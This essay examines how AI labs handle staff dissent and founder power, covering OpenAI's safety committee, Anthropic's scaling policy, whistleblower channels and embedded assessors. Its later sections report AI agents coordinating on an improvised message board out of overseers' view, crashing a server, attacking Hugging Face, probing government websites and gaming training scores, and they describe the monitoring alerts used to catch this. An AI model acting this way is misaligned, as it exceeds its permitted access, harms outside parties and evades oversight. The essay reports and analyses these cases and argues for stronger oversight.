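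Authority rarely passes smoothly from a charismatic leader to an office. Weber wrote in *Economy and Society* that people don't easily forget claims based on the leader's personal charisma, and that these claims then conflict with the authority of the office. OpenAI's directors lost a conflict of this kind in 2023, when they fired Sam Altman as CEO and he returned within days.

### Two organisations for alcoholics

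In 1986 the organisational researchers Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer compared two American organisations whose founders were charismatic in roughly Weber's sense. Bill Wilson co-founded Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) in 1935. Marty Mann, an early AA member, founded what became the National Council on Alcoholism in 1944 to persuade the public that alcoholism was a disease. Trice and Beyer concluded that AA had routinized its founder's charisma and that the council largely had not.

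They pointed to several things that AA did and the council mostly did not. AA built an administration that could run without Wilson and put his ideas into writing. Members told their own stories of drinking and recovery at meetings, so people no longer had to hear the message from him. AA also settled who would take over from its founders and kept to its original purpose. The council continued to rely on Mann much more than AA relied on Wilson.

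AA's rules protect dissent too. Wilson's *Twelve Concepts for World Service* gives minorities a right of appeal. After an important vote at the annual conference, the losing side can speak again, and anyone on the winning side who has changed their mind can ask for a new vote. AA's trustees and delegates also resisted Wilson himself, which shows that an organisation can revere its founder and still refuse him. He wanted recovering alcoholics to be a majority of the trustees, and campaigned for about ten years before AA agreed in 1966.

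AA had an easier task than an AI lab, however. It has no product to launch, and its local groups run themselves, so a group that dislikes a decision can usually ignore it. Trice and Beyer also studied only two organisations, and they were not studying dissent. Later research did not add much. *How is charisma routinized?*, a dissertation that builds on their work, quotes two leadership researchers who wrote in 1998 that "we know almost nothing" about the process.

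### Why a founder might need people who disagree

Wilson could not make AA's members do anything, and a founder who pays his staff has a milder version of the same problem. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), the economists Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar model a leader who chooses between two projects and an employee who carries out the chosen one. Each has a favourite, and the leader also has evidence about which project is more likely to succeed. The leader can't order the employee to work hard, and she works harder on a project if she likes it and expects it to succeed.

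Suppose a lab has to choose between two designs for its next model. One is fast, but people can't read its reasoning. The other is slower and readable. The two are equally likely to be the right choice until the evidence comes in, and the evidence is correct 60% of the time. The engineer's effort is:

effort = chance that the design is right × how much she likes it

Her liking is 1 for the design she prefers and 0.5 for the other. The project succeeds only if the design is right and her effort pays off:

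chance of success = chance that the design is right × effort

The founder prefers the fast design and values a success with it 1.5 times as much as one with the readable design. Suppose the evidence favours the readable design, but the engineer also prefers the fast one. The readable design's chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18, and the fast design's is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16. The founder counts the fast design's chance as 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.24, so he chooses it despite the evidence. If the engineer prefers the readable design instead, its chance rises to 0.36 and the fast design's falls to 0.08, which the founder counts as 0.12, so he follows the evidence and chooses the readable design.

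| Engineer prefers | Evidence favours | Founder chooses | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | Fast | 36% |
| Fast | Readable | Fast | 16% |
| Readable | Fast | Fast | 18% |
| Readable | Readable | Readable | 36% |

The like-minded pair succeeds 26% of the time on average, and the divided pair 27%. The gain is small because disagreement reduces motivation. When the evidence favours the fast design, the sceptical engineer puts in half as much effort, and the chance of success halves too.

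Disagreement has a second benefit if the engineer can't see the evidence. A founder whose engineer shares his preferences always picks the fast design, so she learns nothing from his choice. If her preferences differ from his, and she knows this forces him to follow the evidence, she can take his choice of the fast design as a sign that the evidence supports it. She then works harder than she would for a leader who always chose it.

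In this model, the founder takes account of the engineer without anyone raising an objection, because he needs her work, just as General Groves needed the physicists who threatened to stay away from Los Alamos. A lab gives up this check on its founder if it hires only people who share his outlook, or if it puts its doubters in a separate team whose work no launch depends on. The check could also weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering, because a founder doesn't have to win over an AI that writes his code.

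The same economists, with Julien Sauvagnat, later looked for the effect in large American companies. They measured the share of top executives who had joined before the current chief executive took over, assuming these executives owed him less. Companies with a smaller share were less profitable, and their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. This is only a correlation, since such companies may have had other problems. At a company still run by its original founder, the share is zero because no executive can have joined before the founder.

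### Who can stop a release?

A lab whose staff mostly agree with the founder can still give someone else the power to stop him. The mechanisms OpenAI and Anthropic have created vary widely in how much power they give.

| Device | Who chooses the people | What they can stop | Have they overruled a founder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Any model release | Two formal delays, no known dispute |
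| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Nothing directly, but they can replace four of seven directors | No known case |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Executives run it, and the board approves changes | Training or release, on terms the company can rewrite | No known case |
| Internal reporting channels | Managers | Nothing | No known case |
| Embedded assessors | Their own organisations, by agreement with the lab | Nothing, but they can publish | No known case |

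OpenAI's safety committee is the strongest of these offices. The company announced it in May 2024, less than ten days after breaking up the Superalignment team (Fortune, 2024). Altman was one of the first members but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. According to Fortune (2025), the committee's four members could halt a release if the model might help someone build weapons or if a badly designed chatbot might harm its users' mental health.

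When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on keeping this power. They also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review by advocates who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, contains the best evidence of what the committee has done. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had delayed a model many other times. He said nobody had pushed back.

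This shows that the committee does more than approve what it receives. But if nobody pushed back, it has not yet had to overrule a founder who badly wanted to go ahead. Altman may respect its authority, or the committee may have asked only for short delays he could easily accept. Nobody has published which models it delayed, for how long, or whether an employee's warning prompted the requests.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. They must therefore rely heavily on what OpenAI's employees and executives tell them, which was also a problem for the old board.

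Paul Christiano, who once worked on alignment at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Anyone at OpenAI who shares that fear now has an ally on the committee, which can halt a release. His career also shows how small the pool of overseers is, since he has moved between the same few organisations as the people he oversees.

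Anthropic's trust has more power over who sits on the board, but it can't halt a release itself. An employee with an objection would have to persuade the trustees, who would then have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule Dario Amodei. That might work in a long dispute over the company's direction, but it would be far too slow the week before a launch. The founders also hold enough votes that an open fight would be risky for the trust.

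### Promises that the company can rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was supposed to work faster, because it settled some decisions in advance. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. It promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran those safeguards. An engineer who thought the company had reached that point could cite the policy instead of arguing about whether pausing was wise.

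Later versions contained less that she could cite. The second, from October 2024, left Anthropic more room to decide which safeguards were good enough. In May 2025, about a week before releasing a model under its third level of safeguards, the company narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered some sophisticated insiders. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping model training at Anthropic would not have helped anyone. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

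Kaplan's argument may be right, for the same reasons that people want a careful lab at the frontier. The third version also committed Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports, which could help critics inside and outside the company. But an employee who wants a pause must now show both that the danger is serious and that her employer is in the lead. If a rival is ahead, her point about danger no longer counts for much. The company changed the old rule before anyone publicly invoked it, so no founder had to break it.

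In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of its forthcoming Astra model, as its Preparedness Framework required, after finding signs that the model might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

However, OpenAI had never specified which safeguards a model that dangerous would need. It had planned to add them to its framework before any model reached that level, but had not updated the framework since April 2025. It therefore had to work out the safeguards after the danger appeared, with a nearly finished model on hold. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

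Legal enforcement can also make companies promise less. Under SB 53, a California law, large developers face penalties for failing to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with the law, which Not For Private Gain calls a watered-down version of the company's Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the newer document only allows for it. An employee who objects that the company skipped outside testing can cite the stronger promise, but a regulator may be able to penalize OpenAI only for breaking the weaker one.

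### Somewhere to send a complaint

A policy is useful to a dissenter only if she can report a breach to someone other than the person responsible for it. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a director if the report was about the officer. The company also promised not to retaliate. But it gave the officer's job to Kaplan, one of its founders, so an employee who thinks a founder has broken the policy would first have to consider how another founder is likely to react. Kaplan may be sympathetic, since he has signed a public call for ways to slow AI research, but another officer might not be.

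OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, five months after the scandal over its exit agreements. Employees can go to a manager, to the legal or personnel departments, or to an anonymous hotline, and the policy forbids retaliation. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI, among the companies it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Staff can therefore compare what happened to them with what the company promised. But the company investigates the complaints itself, and the hotline can't delay anything.

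SB 53 gives whistleblowers some legal protection, but it does not make a company accept their objections. Since January 2026, large developers in California may not punish staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, if those staff work on the most serious safety risks. The companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell senior officers and directors about reports every quarter.

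### Outsiders inside the building

Outside evaluators have less to fear from a founder than employees do. Until recently, they mostly examined models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), for example, OpenAI reported giving outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their best internal models and also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI, but the companies decided which of that information METR could publish.

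The embedded assessors of autumn 2026 are supposed to see more of the company itself. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors come from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

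A redaction that removes a password does little harm, but one that removes the only number showing how close a model came to a dangerous threshold does a lot. A report published six weeks after a launch can help readers learn from the mistake, but the objection in it comes too late to stop the release.

Assessors could also give employees a new way to raise objections. An engineer whose manager has ignored her might tell METR, which could check her claim and publish it under its own name. This would be difficult at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and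 that none could read the company's internal messages.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list of approved speakers, that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen them. After the October dismissals, the list at least shows some staff which conversations with outsiders OpenAI allows, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to speak without OpenAI knowing.

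The assessors' only real power is publicity, which they have used. NPR says a recent report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research prompted concern in the field and calls for new regulation. No lab has yet announced that it held back a model because an embedded assessor objected.

### What objections changed in 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped work several times in August and September 2026, while many current and former employees were warning about the dangers. The warnings may have contributed, but the timing alone does not prove that they did.

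| Date | Decision | Main reason given | Evidence that staff objections caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Slow the development of Astra | Signs of dangerous cyber abilities | None, and a written rule required it |
| 18 August | Announce a two-week training pause and keep the largest run on hold | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | None |
| 25 September | Pause training of the latest models | Need for more safeguards | Weak |
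| 28 September | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' security concerns | Moderate |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August measures to the attack and to what the company was learning about Astra, and does not mention objections from staff. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described the measures as part of a broader tightening of its standards, not just a reaction to the attack. Employees may well have argued for them in private, but there is no public evidence that they did.

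The September training pause came after more open dissent. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes a company meeting that month where Altman discussed a joint pause with rival labs, following resignations and widely read warnings from former researchers. But on the day OpenAI stopped the training, it also disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Lawmakers were also pressing the labs to slow down, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Any of these alone could have been enough to prompt the pause.

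OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best candidate for a case where staff objections changed a release. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. The model had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

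Researchers raised a concern, and OpenAI did not release the model. The report connects the two, which is stronger evidence than the sequence of events alone. But nobody has described a manager who wanted to release the model and then gave way. If the researchers' job was to test the model and it failed, the company may have followed its usual procedure without any disagreement. That would still be a good outcome, but it would not show that OpenAI acts on objections its leaders dislike.

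Altman had other reasons to accept a delay. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five days earlier he had told the council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. Industry leaders were due to meet President Trump at the White House the day after the announcement. Releasing a model that his own researchers considered unsafe would have been embarrassing that week, so the researchers had more leverage than they would have had in a quieter month.

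The objection was also specific. OpenAI and Anthropic had both traced the summer's incidents partly to their training environments, where models can earn a high score by cheating. According to Fortune, Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that examined the attack on Hugging Face, thought OpenAI's agents had been pursuing high scores rather than a longer-term scheme. The company can pause to repair a fault like that and resume once it is fixed.

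Messages from before the decision would settle most of this. They would show whether OpenAI had already chosen a release date, who wanted to keep it, and whether anyone changed their mind after reading the researchers' results.

### When a channel swallows an objection

Formal channels can also make it easier to ignore a warning. A manager who has sent a concern to the right committee may feel he has dealt with it, and the employee who raised it may stop pressing because somebody else is now responsible. Szilard's colleagues insisted on sending his petition through official channels, and it ended up in a file.

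The events before the Hugging Face attack show that a warning can go through a formal process without stopping the work. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a security test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed such tests three days later. Around 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise for a week that its models were responsible.

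In this account, people noticed a problem, passed it to those whose job was to assess it, and accepted the answer. Nobody suppressed a warning out of devotion to the mission or to Altman. This resembles NASA's treatment of the damaged O-rings much more than the obedience Weber described. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier signs.

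A respected committee can do further harm if its approval replaces other people's judgement. Swatos's point about priests applies here in a weaker form. Engineers may take a safety committee's approval as proof that a model is safe, even if the committee was four part-time directors who had only an afternoon to read a summary. An engineer with doubts then has to contradict the committee as well as her boss.

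Internal reporting channels can also become a test of loyalty. A company with a hotline can more easily treat an employee who goes to a journalist as a rule-breaker, whether or not the hotline works. Treating them this way is sometimes fair, because a leak can do damage that an internal report would have avoided. But the company should then have to show that the hotline leads to decisions.

Some of these problems come from what happens by default when nobody can settle a question. In June, the default was to continue work, but in August OpenAI reversed this for some of its research. If the monitoring system now detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Challenger engineers faced the opposite burden of proof, because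 they had to show that launching was unsafe.

Suppose the system raises 100 such alerts, 10 of them real, and the teams can settle 60% of both the real and the false alerts within half an hour. If work continued by default, 4 real problems would carry on. The new rule would stop all 4, but it would also interrupt 36 harmless runs. OpenAI already accepts considerable overhead for this kind of safety, estimating that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

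The 30-minute rule applies to alerts from a machine, and OpenAI has not announced a similar rule for warnings from employees. A lab could adopt a slower version for employee warnings, in which a release waits until a named person has answered a serious objection in writing. The lab would need to limit who could use the rule and how often, because otherwise one determined employee could hold up every launch. AA dealt with this problem by letting the minority speak again and then counting the votes.
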